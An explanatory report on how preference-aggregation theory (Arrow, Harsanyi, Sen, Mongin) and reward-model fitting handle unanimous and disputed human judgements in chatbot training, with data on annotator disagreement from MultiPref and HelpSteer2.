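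Bazerman (2003) makes the same case to business negotiators in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*. He thinks they too often compromise on every issue when they could trade across issues. The American Political Science Association's Task Force on Negotiating Agreement in Politics distinguishes such trades, in which each side gives something up, from solutions that are good for everyone with no loss, which it describes as relatively rare. The plan to lock phones away during lessons but let pupils call home was of this rarer type, because it gave all three teachers what they wanted.

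### Agreements that people miss

Ines and Tom can make their trade only if someone notices it. Negotiation experiments measure fairly cleanly how often people miss such trades, because the experimenters assign the participants' interests and so know which agreements would be better for both.

Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 such experiments. They call it the "lose-lose effect" when two people with compatible interests settle on an outcome that is worse for both than another readily available one. According to the Task Force, the review found that in 20% of cases the parties missed deals that would have left both better off.

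Some of the missed agreements required no trade. Bazerman describes a simulation by Leigh Thompson in which pairs negotiated eight issues, and both sides wanted the same outcome on two of them. On at least one of those two, 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome. Negotiators who did get the shared outcome often believed they had beaten the other side. Bazerman gives the example of a company and its employees who both want more staff training. An employee might ask for less training than they want because they expect management to refuse.

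Overlooking a shared interest is a different mistake from overlooking a possible trade. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that wrongly assuming the other side wants the opposite appeared to be unrelated to wrongly assuming that the total to be shared is fixed. Taking part in a negotiation also seems to make shared interests harder to see. In an experiment in *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely to detect compatible interests than the negotiators they were watching.

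In another experiment, pairs of students negotiated the sale of a service station. The owner will not accept less than $500,000 and the buyer will not pay more than $400,000, so they cannot agree on price alone. But the owner also wants a job after returning from a long trip, and the buyer will need a manager. An offer of $395,000 plus the job suits both. The Task Force reports that only 39% of pairs found a deal of this kind. When the experimenters told buyers to imagine the seller's thoughts and interests, 76% of pairs found one. When they told buyers to imagine the seller's feelings, 54% did, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

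A researcher who had asked these students only about price would have concluded that no pair could resolve their conflict. Knowing the seller's reason for selling resolved it, but people rarely exchange such information unprompted. In another experiment that the Task Force cites, about one in five negotiators volunteered something about their own situation, and only 7% asked about the other side's. Two annotators who choose different answers may likewise both prefer a third they haven't seen.

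Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of negotiation analysis, proposed that after two parties sign an agreement, a third party should look for another one that both would prefer. Either side can veto the new agreement and keep the original. This procedure, called a "post-settlement settlement," matches the definition of dominance almost exactly. Bazerman recommends it as a low-risk way to find trades that the negotiators missed.

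People can miss a change that would benefit both sides, or decline it when they see it. Kersten and Noronha (1998), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises*, cite an experiment in which only 10% of 90 pairs reached a compromise that could not be improved for both sides. They cite another in which students who had settled on an inferior compromise saw a superior one and did not want to switch.

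Kersten and Noronha argue that such behaviour can be rational. In their stylised example, a trade union and a company negotiate over pay and the output required for a bonus. The union's analyst shows that a planned offer would be inefficient under any plausible management preferences. The senior negotiator makes the offer anyway, because it signals a large concession and leaves room for later moves. An annotator who compares two drafts has no later round to prepare for, so this reason should matter less to them. But the example shows how a formal score can leave out something a person cares about. When both people turn down a supposed improvement, the researcher may have mismeasured what they want.

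Who makes a proposal can also affect how people judge it. Bazerman describes a 1990 study by the psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger, in which people judged an arms reduction proposal. When the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union, but only 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union when the interviewer implied that it came from US president Ronald Reagan.

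Under other conditions, bargainers do avoid outcomes that are worse for both. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, found that people avoided an equal division of earnings when another available outcome was better for both players. Earnings are easy to compare, which probably helped. Readers comparing two finished drafts are in a similar position because they only have to recognise the better text, not invent it. Whoever writes the drafts has the harder task of finding that text, and language models have now taken on this task in experiments with divided groups.

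### When there is nothing to trade

Some disagreements remain however hard anyone searches for a better output, for example when the answer has to be yes or no. If a user asks whether 16-year-olds should have the vote and insists on a verdict, the writer cannot take a middle position. A reader mildly in favour may still prefer a clear, well-argued "no" to a garbled "yes". But if a reader cares more about getting a "yes" than about everything else in the text, no improvement to the "no" answer will be enough. Setting out both sides without a verdict may be acceptable to everyone, but it doesn't give the user what they asked for.

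Dividing a fixed quantity is another such case. Suppose a voter guide has room for 300 words on two candidates, and each candidate's supporters want as many as possible. Unless the current guide leaves space unused, one group can gain words only if the other loses them. Bazerman gives a similar example of haggling over a piece of jewellery in a bazaar, where price is the only issue. A second issue sometimes makes a trade possible, as the job did in the service station sale. One candidate's supporters might accept fewer words if their candidate is listed first.

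Rivalry can make one side's gain the other's loss even when the subject matter doesn't. The Task Force quotes the Republican senator Pat Toomey, who said that some in his party "did not want to be seen helping the president" do something the president wanted done. A person who mainly wants the other side to fail will treat its approval of a proposal as a reason to reject the proposal.

A milder version of this arises when people care about what others get to read. Rosa and Sam are on opposite sides of a dispute that a chatbot is summarising for a newsletter. If each wants their own argument included and doesn't mind the other's, adding a missing argument helps one without hurting the other. But suppose each gains 3 points when their own argument appears and loses 1 when the other's does. Both prefer a summary with both arguments, which gives them 2 points each, to one with neither, which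 gives them 0. But if the summary already contains only Rosa's argument, adding Sam's lowers her score from 3 to 2 while raising his from −1 to 2. No rewording will change that as long as she wants his argument left out. If each loses 5 points instead of 1 from the other's argument, both prefer a summary with neither argument to one with both.

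## What aggregation does with unanimous preferences

Rosa and Sam may never agree on the newsletter summary, but a developer who trains a chatbot on both their comparisons still needs a single set of scores. An aggregation rule is any method that turns a preference profile into a single ranking or set of scores. The weak Pareto principle requires only that if everyone strictly prefers one output to another, the rule ranks or scores it higher. Economists and philosophers have disputed even this requirement, and some ways of training a reward model violate it.

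### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy both the weak Pareto principle and four other conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out. The rule must work for every possible preference profile. It must rank all the options consistently, possibly with ties. It must not have a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows. And the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

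Familiar rules each give up at least one of them.

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Consistent ranking |
| The same, but only for an odd group whose members differ on length alone | Working for every profile |
| Borda count (explained below) | Independence |
| Copy Ana's ranking | No dictator |
| Always rank the drafts alphabetically | Weak Pareto |

The alphabetical rule has no dictator and always produces consistent rankings, but it ignores everyone's preferences. Of the five conditions, only the Pareto principle requires the ranking to follow anyone's preferences.

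Unanimous preferences rarely constrain the aggregate ranking much. The teachers in the phone example all agreed on only one pair of drafts, preferring C to D. Four drafts have 24 possible rankings without ties, and 12 of them put C above D. If we also require A to be above D, because A weakly dominates D, 8 rankings remain, and any of A, B or C can still come first.

A cautious rule could rank X above Y only when everyone strictly prefers X, and call every other pair a tie. Draft B would then tie with both C and D, even though C ranks above D. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if we allow inconsistent ties like these and keep Arrow's other conditions, the only rules left are what he called liberum veto oligarchies. In these, a fixed set of people gets its way whenever its members all agree, and each member can stop the group from ranking any pair against their own preference. Under the cautious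 rule, everyone belongs to the oligarchy. A smaller oligarchy would leave fewer ties, but only by overriding the people outside it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow's rules use only each person's ordering. The economist John Harsanyi reached a more constructive result in 1955 by adding preferences between gambles. Suppose that each person and the group rank gambles by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity, meaning that it is indifferent between two gambles when everyone is, and prefers a gamble that dominates another. According to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the group's value for an outcome must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' values, plus an arbitrary constant.

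We can treat the teachers' ratings as such values. A coin toss between drafts A and B is then worth 5 to Ana (the average of 7 and 3), 5 to Chloe and 4.5 to Ben. All three rate C at 5, so C weakly dominates the coin toss, and the group must prefer C to it. Which of A, B and C is best still depends on the weights. The table gives Ana and Chloe a weight of 1 each and varies Ben's.

| Ben's weight | A | B | C | D |
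|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **14** | 10.5 | 12.5 | 8 |
| 1.25 | 15.5 | 15.75 | **16.25** | 9.5 |
| 2 | 17 | **21** | 20 | 11 |

Draft C beats D whatever positive weights we choose, but which draft comes first depends on Ben's weight. A comes first when that weight is below 1, C when it is between 1 and 1.5, and B when it is above 1.5.

The theorem doesn't determine these weights. A person's choices between gambles determine his values only up to a zero point and a unit. If we doubled all of Ben's numbers, they would describe the same choices, but the effect on the group would be the same as doubling his weight. Equal weights therefore mean little until someone decides how Ben's units compare with Ana's, and agreement among the teachers can't settle that.

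### Sen's liberal paradox

Arrow thought only someone with "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could object to the Pareto principle. Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, objected that it can conflict with individual freedom. His example involves two men, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings as follows.

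| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it even more. Prude would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd read it.

A liberal would let each man decide about his own reading. If Prude is not going to read the book, Lewd decides whether to read it, and he would rather read it than leave it unread. So "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". If Lewd is not going to read it, Prude decides, and he would rather not read it, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it". The three rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome we choose,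 another ranks above it.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) states the general theorem that no rule that works for every preference profile can both respect unanimity and let at least two people each decide alone between some pair of options. The theorem doesn't assume Arrow's independence condition, and it applies even to rules that only choose one option instead of ranking them all.

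One reply is that the two men can make a deal. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes an account in which they agree that Prude will read the book. Both prefer this to Lewd reading it, which is what happens if each pleases himself. Since both would be giving up their rights voluntarily, a liberal need not object. But once Prude has the book, he would rather not read it. Holding him to the deal means making him read a book he finds disgusting because Lewd likes the idea.

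Another reply is to limit which preferences count. If each man cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and both would be satisfied. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (List, 2004) describes such restrictions as a standard escape route. But people do care about what others read, so someone has to decide which of those concerns should not count. Another option is to apply unanimity only to the choice of a code of rights, then let people act as they like within it, even if Lewd and Prude both regret the outcome.

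Sen criticized the assumption behind the Pareto principle that only people's preferences matter, regardless of the motives or rights involved. His example does not count against unanimity in general, because it depends on people who care more about each other's affairs than about their own. For instance, two users might each be able to choose how crude his own chatbot is but mainly want to control the other's.

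Mishra concludes much more broadly that a model trained democratically by RLHF can never respect every user's private preferences. The theorem guarantees only that some combinations of rankings produce the conflict, and Mishra's own example is not one of them. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. The first ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra gives the second annotator the right to decide between "not fascist" and "complicated". Choosing "not fascist" respects that right and goes against no unanimous preference.

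### Agreement for opposite reasons

People can agree on a choice because they disagree about the facts, like the two duellists who each expect to win. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argued that such agreement is no reason to favour the choice. He imagines a poor country with old traditions, where two groups both want a bridge to a richer and more westernised neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the old way of life and is glad of it. The other loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience.

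In an example with invented numbers, not building is worth 0 to everyone. For the modernisers, a little convenience is worth less than 0 because it prolongs a way of life they want to end.

| | Value of upheaval | Value of a little convenience | Believed chance of upheaval | Expected value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisers | +10 | −5 | 80% | +7 |
| Traditionalists | −12 | +4 | 20% | +0.8 |
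| Average of the two | −1 | −0.5 | 50% | −0.75 |

Both groups expect to gain, but one of them is bound to lose. If the upheaval comes, the traditionalists lose 12, and if it doesn't, the modernisers lose 5. With the averaged values, the bridge is a bad idea however likely the upheaval is, since both results are worse than not building.

So a planner who adds up values as in Harsanyi's theorem and uses a single estimate of the odds would reject a project that everyone supports. Mongin had proved a general version of this in 1995. When beliefs and values both differ, a group with coherent beliefs and values of its own can respect strict unanimity only by adopting one person's beliefs or one person's values. If it must also respect weak dominance, no rule works.

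Mongin's objection doesn't depend on this theorem or on anyone being irrational. A person who judges on behalf of the group needs reasons, and the Pareto principle lets her draw them only from the members. Here the members' reasons conflict, so their agreement gives her no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse.

A defender of unanimity could answer that the people want the bridge and have a right to decide. Mongin treats this as a separate claim, since citizens may be entitled to build something that is bad for them. He thinks spurious unanimity raises a problem for the case for democratic decisions but does not defeat it.

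Some economists, including Peter Hammond, instead apply the Pareto principle only to outcomes, not to choices made under uncertainty. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, so should the group, but the group forms its own view of the odds. Mongin complains that they never explain how the group should form that view. He also finds merit in the criticism that outcomes are rarely final. For example, an upheaval might lead to prosperity or civil unrest, so people's preferences about it also depend on beliefs that may differ.

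A narrower principle would respect unanimity only when people agree about both the odds and the values. This avoids the impossibility theorem, but Mongin shows that even agreement about odds can mislead. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. Someone who draws a white ball reasons that the other person's ball is probably black, so the number of white balls drawn is probably one, which is odd. Someone who draws a black ball thinks the number is probably zero, which is even. If both report that an odd number is more likely, an observer can deduce that both drew white, so the number is two and their unanimous opinion is certainly wrong. They would correct it if they told each other what they thought, so the example works only when people don't share their opinions, which is how annotators usually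 work.

Mongin also extends his argument to cases without uncertainty, where it seems to rule out too much, since hardly any compromise would count. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists only the second, but each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other, so both favor the bridge. Mongin denies that their agreement should bind an observer. Ines and Tom's trade over the pension guide has the same structure, since each accepted an unwelcome feature to get a welcome one. Neither had made a mistake or would regret the trade. The original bridge example is more troubling because one group is going to find out that it was wrong.

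For chatbot answers, this suggests that unanimity is most trustworthy when readers can judge everything they care about from the text, and less so when an answer's value depends on facts they dispute, as with investment advice.

### What a flexible reward model does

Setting these objections aside, a reward model should at least give a higher score to an answer that everyone prefers. The usual Bradley–Terry method does this when each answer has its own freely adjustable score, because it then ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count.

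Under the Borda count, a draft earns one point each time a person ranks it above another draft, and half a point for a tie. In the phone example, A earns 6.5 points, C earns 6, B earns 4 and D earns 1.5. If everyone prefers C to D, then anyone who prefers D to some other draft also prefers C to that draft. C therefore earns at least as many points as D against every other draft, plus a point from each person for ranking above D, so the Borda count can never reverse a unanimous preference.

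The Bradley–Terry scores follow the same order because, at the best fit, each draft's predicted share of wins against the others equals its actual share. If the prediction were too low, raising the draft's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the draft with more actual wins must have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues prove this and trace the equality of predicted and actual shares to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The proof assumes that annotators compare every draft against the same mix of rivals and that the best-fitting scores are finite.

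Fitting the model to the three teachers gives scores of about 2.1 for A, 1.9 for C, 1.1 for B and 0 for D. These scores correctly rank C above D, but they imply only an 87% chance that a randomly chosen teacher prefers C to D. All three teachers prefer C, so the scores lose the information that the preference was unanimous.

The Borda count's failure of independence also shows up with chatbots. Suppose the chatbot writes a near-copy of C that every teacher ranks just below C. Then C earns 9 points and A earns 8.5, so C overtakes A although no teacher has changed how they rank the two. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could happen often. They describe a remedy that gives less weight during training to answers with many close neighbours.

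A separate drawback of relying on comparisons is that the highest-scoring answer under this method does not always have the highest average value to people.

### How a unanimous preference can lose

A real reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it cannot have a separate adjustable score for every answer. It computes features of a text and turns them into a score. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They proved that with the Bradley–Terry fit and many similar methods, the best-fitting linear reward can score B higher than A even though everyone prefers A.

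*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why and reduces the example to four responses. The version below keeps the same layout but uses rounder numbers. The reward model uses two features, detail and clarity.

| Response | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| W | 210 | 110 |
| X | 110 | 110 |
| Y | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 9 | 11 |

Four annotators compare every pair of responses. Three of them value clarity twice as much as detail, so they rank the responses W, X, Z, Y from best to worst. The fourth cares only about brevity and ranks them Z, Y, X, W. They disagree on every pair except Z and Y. All four prefer Z to Y, three because it is clearer and one because it is shorter.

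The best-fitting reward gives each point of detail a weight of about 0.0055 and each point of clarity about 0.0029. Z has one less point of detail than Y and one more point of clarity, so its score is about 0.0026 lower. The reward model therefore ranks Y above Z, even though all four annotators prefer Z.

A linear reward has only two weights here, and the five disputed pairs almost completely determine both. W and X differ only in detail, and the annotators split three to one between them, so a moderate weight on detail fits best. The comparisons of W and X with Y and Z then nearly fix the weight on clarity. Changing the weights to put Z above Y would worsen the fit on these five pairs and barely improve it on the sixth, because Y and Z are so similar that the model predicts a nearly even split between them whatever the weights are.

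If Z differed from Y by five points on each feature instead of one, the best fit would rank the two correctly. The reversal depends on the unanimous difference being small compared with the disputed ones. The same mechanism can also override a large majority, because if one annotator preferred Y to Z, there would be even less reason to change the weights.

Disagreement also keeps the scores from growing. If the annotators all agreed, the model could keep improving its fit by making every gap larger. When one in four disagrees, a very large gap fits badly because it makes that person's choices look almost impossible. Hollender and Kraiczy liken this to a limited budget, and they show that such a limit alone can cause a reversal, even with one annotator. Suppose her weights on two features are 0.5 and 1, and the responses have feature values (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). She slightly prefers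 the third response to the second. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the best-fitting weights are about 0.998 and 0.055. Nearly all the weight goes to the first feature, which separates the first response from the other two, and the third response ends up below the second.

### Bigger models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible models can have the same problem. They first consider polynomial rewards, which can also use squares, products and higher powers of the features. For any fixed maximum degree, they construct a set of responses and three voters for which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. They prove the same for neural networks that have a single hidden layer with any fixed number of units from two up, if the size of the network's parameters is suitably limited.

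These constructions use more responses as the model becomes more flexible. Four are enough for a linear reward, 8 for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for one of degree 10. The construction for a network with two hidden units uses 27. It takes more disputes to constrain a larger model, so flexibility helps for a fixed set of responses but gives no general guarantee.

Flexibility can also increase error. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove that richer features let a reward model distinguish more responses but expose it to more majority cycles, which no single set of scores can reproduce. On real preference data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features. But cycles do not explain the reversal of Z and Y. Unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle, so some set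 of scores always agrees with all of them.

Changing the data works better in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even on pairs that no one has compared, under these conditions:

- Each annotator's preferences follow a linear score of the same features.
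- At least two annotators have different preferences.
- The comparisons cover all directions evenly.
- All differences have the same length.

With such data, and with the overall size of the weights fixed, the reward's fit to each annotator depends only on how closely its weights align with that annotator's. If the reward reversed a preference that all the annotators share, shifting its weights towards that preference would align them more closely with every annotator's. The fit would improve for all of them, so the original weights could not have been the best.

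A developer can easily make the differences equal in length by rescaling each one before training. The guarantee also holds when lengths vary randomly, as long as the variation is bounded and follows the same pattern for every direction and annotator, but it can fail when lengths depend on direction. Covering all directions evenly is much harder, because a real model may have thousands of features. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons this would take. They also prove that the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking even when coverage is even.

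Ge and colleagues instead replace the usual training method with a rule that considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Such a ranking always exists in their model, because each annotator's own ranking is one. Among these rankings, the rule favours responses that win more majority votes. They also prove that a linear rule cannot guarantee respect for unanimity if it uses only the majority's preference between each pair of responses, so developers who reduce annotators' votes to a majority verdict before training lose information they would need for that guarantee.

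These failures are all constructed cases. The proofs show that a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference, but not how often deployed models do. The linear model also holds the features fixed, whereas developers often train them together with the final score. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that their results extend to transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. Trained reward models often score disputed pairs decisively, but that is a different fault from reversing a unanimous preference.

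Halpern and colleagues do not expect perfect unanimity to be common among annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy agree, and suggest that the property matters more when the voters are written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, rather than people. Some developers train on judgements of which answer better follows each principle. Three principles would favour the same answer in a quarter of pairs even if they were unrelated, so a reward model would have many unanimous comparisons to get right. If it got one wrong, it could give the higher score to the answer that was less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

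### Ordinary voting rules

Ge and colleagues describe respect for unanimity as a basic requirement that every standard voting method meets when it can rank the options freely. This is true only if ties don't count as violations. Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, simulated elections under 13 voting rules and counted a violation whenever everyone preferred X to Y but the rule did not rank X strictly above Y. Seven rules, including the Borda count, never violated unanimity, but the other six sometimes did. The table shows how often three of those six failed in 10,000 simulated elections for each group size, with six options and random rankings.

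| Rule | 3 voters | 4 voters | 10 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | 63% | 28% | 0.04% |
| Minimax (smallest worst defeat) | 30% | 7% | 0% |
| Nanson (repeatedly drop options with average or lower Borda scores) | 22% | 10% | 0.01% |

Under plurality, these violations are always ties. If everyone prefers X to Y, Y gets no first places and can't finish above X, but the two tie if X gets none either. With three voters and six options, at least three options get no first places and tie for last, even if all the voters rank them in the same order. With three voters and three options, a violation occurs only if everyone shares a favourite and agrees on the order of the other two. The chance of that is 1/9 × 1/4, or about 2.8%, and the simulated figure was 2.65%.

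With ten voters, violations nearly disappear, largely because the voters rarely all agree on any pair of options. Six options make 15 pairs, and ten people with random rankings are unanimous on an average of only 0.03 pairs. With 30 or more voters, no violations occurred in the simulations under any of the rules.

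## How often annotators agree on the better answer

Simulated voters follow whatever distribution a researcher gives them, so they cannot show how often real people agree about chatbot answers. Measuring that requires several people's judgements of the same pair of answers, which developers rarely publish. Earlier public datasets held either one annotator's choice per pair or a single label that merged several choices. Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes behind two such datasets, with help from the people who had collected them.

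### Two datasets with every vote

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, mostly to requests from real users. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, each marking one answer as significantly or slightly better, or the two as tied. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators each, who scored each answer's helpfulness separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

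Annotators had diverging preferences on about 39% of the pairs of answers in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A pair counts as diverging if some annotators prefer one answer and some the other, and at least one of these preferences is significant rather than slight. A pair with three votes for A and one tie does not count, because nobody chose B. A pair with two slight preferences for A and two for B does not count either, even though the annotators are evenly split.

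So the remaining 61% and 76% include some pairs on which annotators weren't unanimous. Zhang and colleagues sorted 500 held-out pairs from MultiPref and 576 from HelpSteer2 into groups that show what these remaining pairs contain.

| Votes on the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging | 36% | 26% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 15% | 12% |
| Majority prefers one answer and nobody prefers the other | 25% | 52% |
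| Majority calls it a tie | 28% | 20% |

The first row includes the pairs in the second. For each pair in the third row, one answer at least weakly dominates the other for the people who judged them. Some pairs in the last row also qualify, since three ties and one vote for A are enough for weak dominance.

Strict dominance is rarer. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed all 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref and found that the two experts on a pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict. On 27.6% of pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. But the experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of those pairs, so all four gave the same verdict on only about 21% of all pairs, including some ties.

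Zhang and colleagues also report quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that accounts for chance and for the size of each disagreement. Annotators rate each pair on a scale from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better". The measure squares the distance between two annotators' ratings of the same pair, so a four-step disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-step disagreement. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the average squared distance to the average expected if the two annotators' ratings were unrelated. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, so the average squared distances were 27% and 39% smaller than expected by chance.

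HelpSteer2's better agreement figures do not show that its annotators were more like-minded. Many of its pairs had only three annotators, which left fewer chances for someone to dissent. People who score answers separately may also judge them differently from people who compare them side by side.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to develop a list of causes, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100. The last column gives this report's judgement about what could remove each kind of disagreement, and is not part of their taxonomy.

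| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | Clarifying question |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, in 356 words or in 53 | Sometimes a third output |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Two styles of Chinese hot pot, compared point by point or under separate headings | Sometimes a third output |
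| Taste | 14% | 22% | A recipe for refried beans in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | A third output, with luck |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Schrödinger's cat, explained at two technical levels | Clarifying question |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | Often none |
| Refusal: inability | 4% | 4% | "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", which one answer calls impossible to evaluate | Correction |
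| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | Sometimes a third output |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Why Latinos are privileged, where both answers challenge the premise | Sometimes a third output |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | A method for finding a generator that actually lists prime numbers | Correction |

A correction is the most reliable of these remedies. If an answer to the garbled sum gives 20, nobody has much reason to prefer either of the original answers. A clarifying question works when annotators have guessed differently about what the user meant or how much physics the user knows. But the user then has to reply before getting an answer, and some people would rather have a guess.

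When two annotators disagree about length, whether a third output would suit both depends on how far apart their preferred lengths are. Suppose one would ideally like 150 words about necklaces and the other 250. The first prefers the 53-word answer and the second the 356-word answer, but a 200-word answer of the same quality is closer to both ideals. If their ideal lengths were 53 and 356 words, no other length would please both. The votes would be the same in either case, so we can't tell from them which kind of disagreement we have.

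The four causes of disagreement that a correction or a clarifying question might address add up to 48% in MultiPref and 60% in HelpSteer2. The share of pairs these remedies could resolve is probably lower, because some pairs have two of these causes and others also have a cause that neither remedy would address. Much of the disagreement is about length, layout, style or refusals, where a better text may exist but nobody can count on finding it.

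These frequencies are rough. The samples were small, and the three authors, who inferred the causes from the texts, agreed only moderately about which causes applied (unweighted kappa of about 0.6 for the full set of labels). "Errors" in the table refers to errors in the chatbot's answers, not annotators' mistakes, and the list has no category for an annotator who wasn't paying attention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste, not annotator error, causes most disagreements. They have good evidence of how the answers differed, but less evidence about whether the same annotator would vote the same way again.

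### Reward models on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give nearly equal scores to two answers that divide people. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models and recorded the probability that each model assigned to the answer it scored higher in a pair. If a model captured disagreement, this probability would be close to 100% where annotators agreed and closer to 50% where they split.

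| MultiPref pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority prefers one answer and nobody prefers the other | 79% | 67% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% |
| Majority calls it a tie | 66% | 58% |

The model was about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, and slightly more confident when people disagreed strongly. In HelpSteer2, the model trained on majority labels gave the answer it preferred a 75% probability on agreed pairs and 72% on disputed ones. Training on every vote instead lowered its confidence on both kinds of pair but hardly changed the gap between them.

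The size of the score gap is therefore almost useless for finding disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a random diverging pair as more disputed than a random agreed one. The MultiPref models in the table scored 0.46 and 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A more successful design predicts an average and a spread for each answer's score instead of a single number. It reached 0.62 on MultiPref and picked the annotators' preferred answer as often as the ordinary model did. It is still a weak detector of disagreement, since it ranks the wrong pair as more disputed almost four times in ten.

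Language models that act as judges have the same fault. On MultiPref, a model given a commonly used judging prompt picked a winner in 73% of pairs where annotators agreed and 74% of pairs where they disagreed. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who optimises a chatbot against such a judge will push it towards one side of a dispute, and won't be able to tell from the verdicts that the dispute exists.

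### Agreement between two people

Most papers report only how often two people agree, and the figures vary widely. Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of pairs in an early public RLHF dataset, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. When Wu asked 50 new participants to judge pairs from that dataset, they matched the existing labels 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

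How ties are counted can affect the agreement rate more than who the annotators are. According to figures cited in *MindTailor* (2026) for MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons from 2023, two people agreed about 63% of the time when a tie counted as a verdict, and about 81% of the time on the comparisons where neither called a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas, two annotators gave the same verdict only 44% of the time but opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), where five annotators each judged 120 pairs of answers, 63% of disagreements were also between a tie and a winner.

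An output can still be weakly dominant if one annotator prefers it and the other calls a tie, but not if they prefer opposite outputs. The two annotators in the study of research ideas could therefore have settled on one of the options, without either objecting, in up to 90% of cases, even though their agreement rate of 44% makes it look as if they disagreed most of the time.

The subject matters too, though not in an obvious way. People who chose the more persuasive of two arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed 56% of the time. One might expect replies to someone in distress to be just as much a matter of taste, but *HEART* (2026) had 15 annotators compare such replies and reports a kappa of 0.67. (This is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, which gives no extra weight to large disagreements.)

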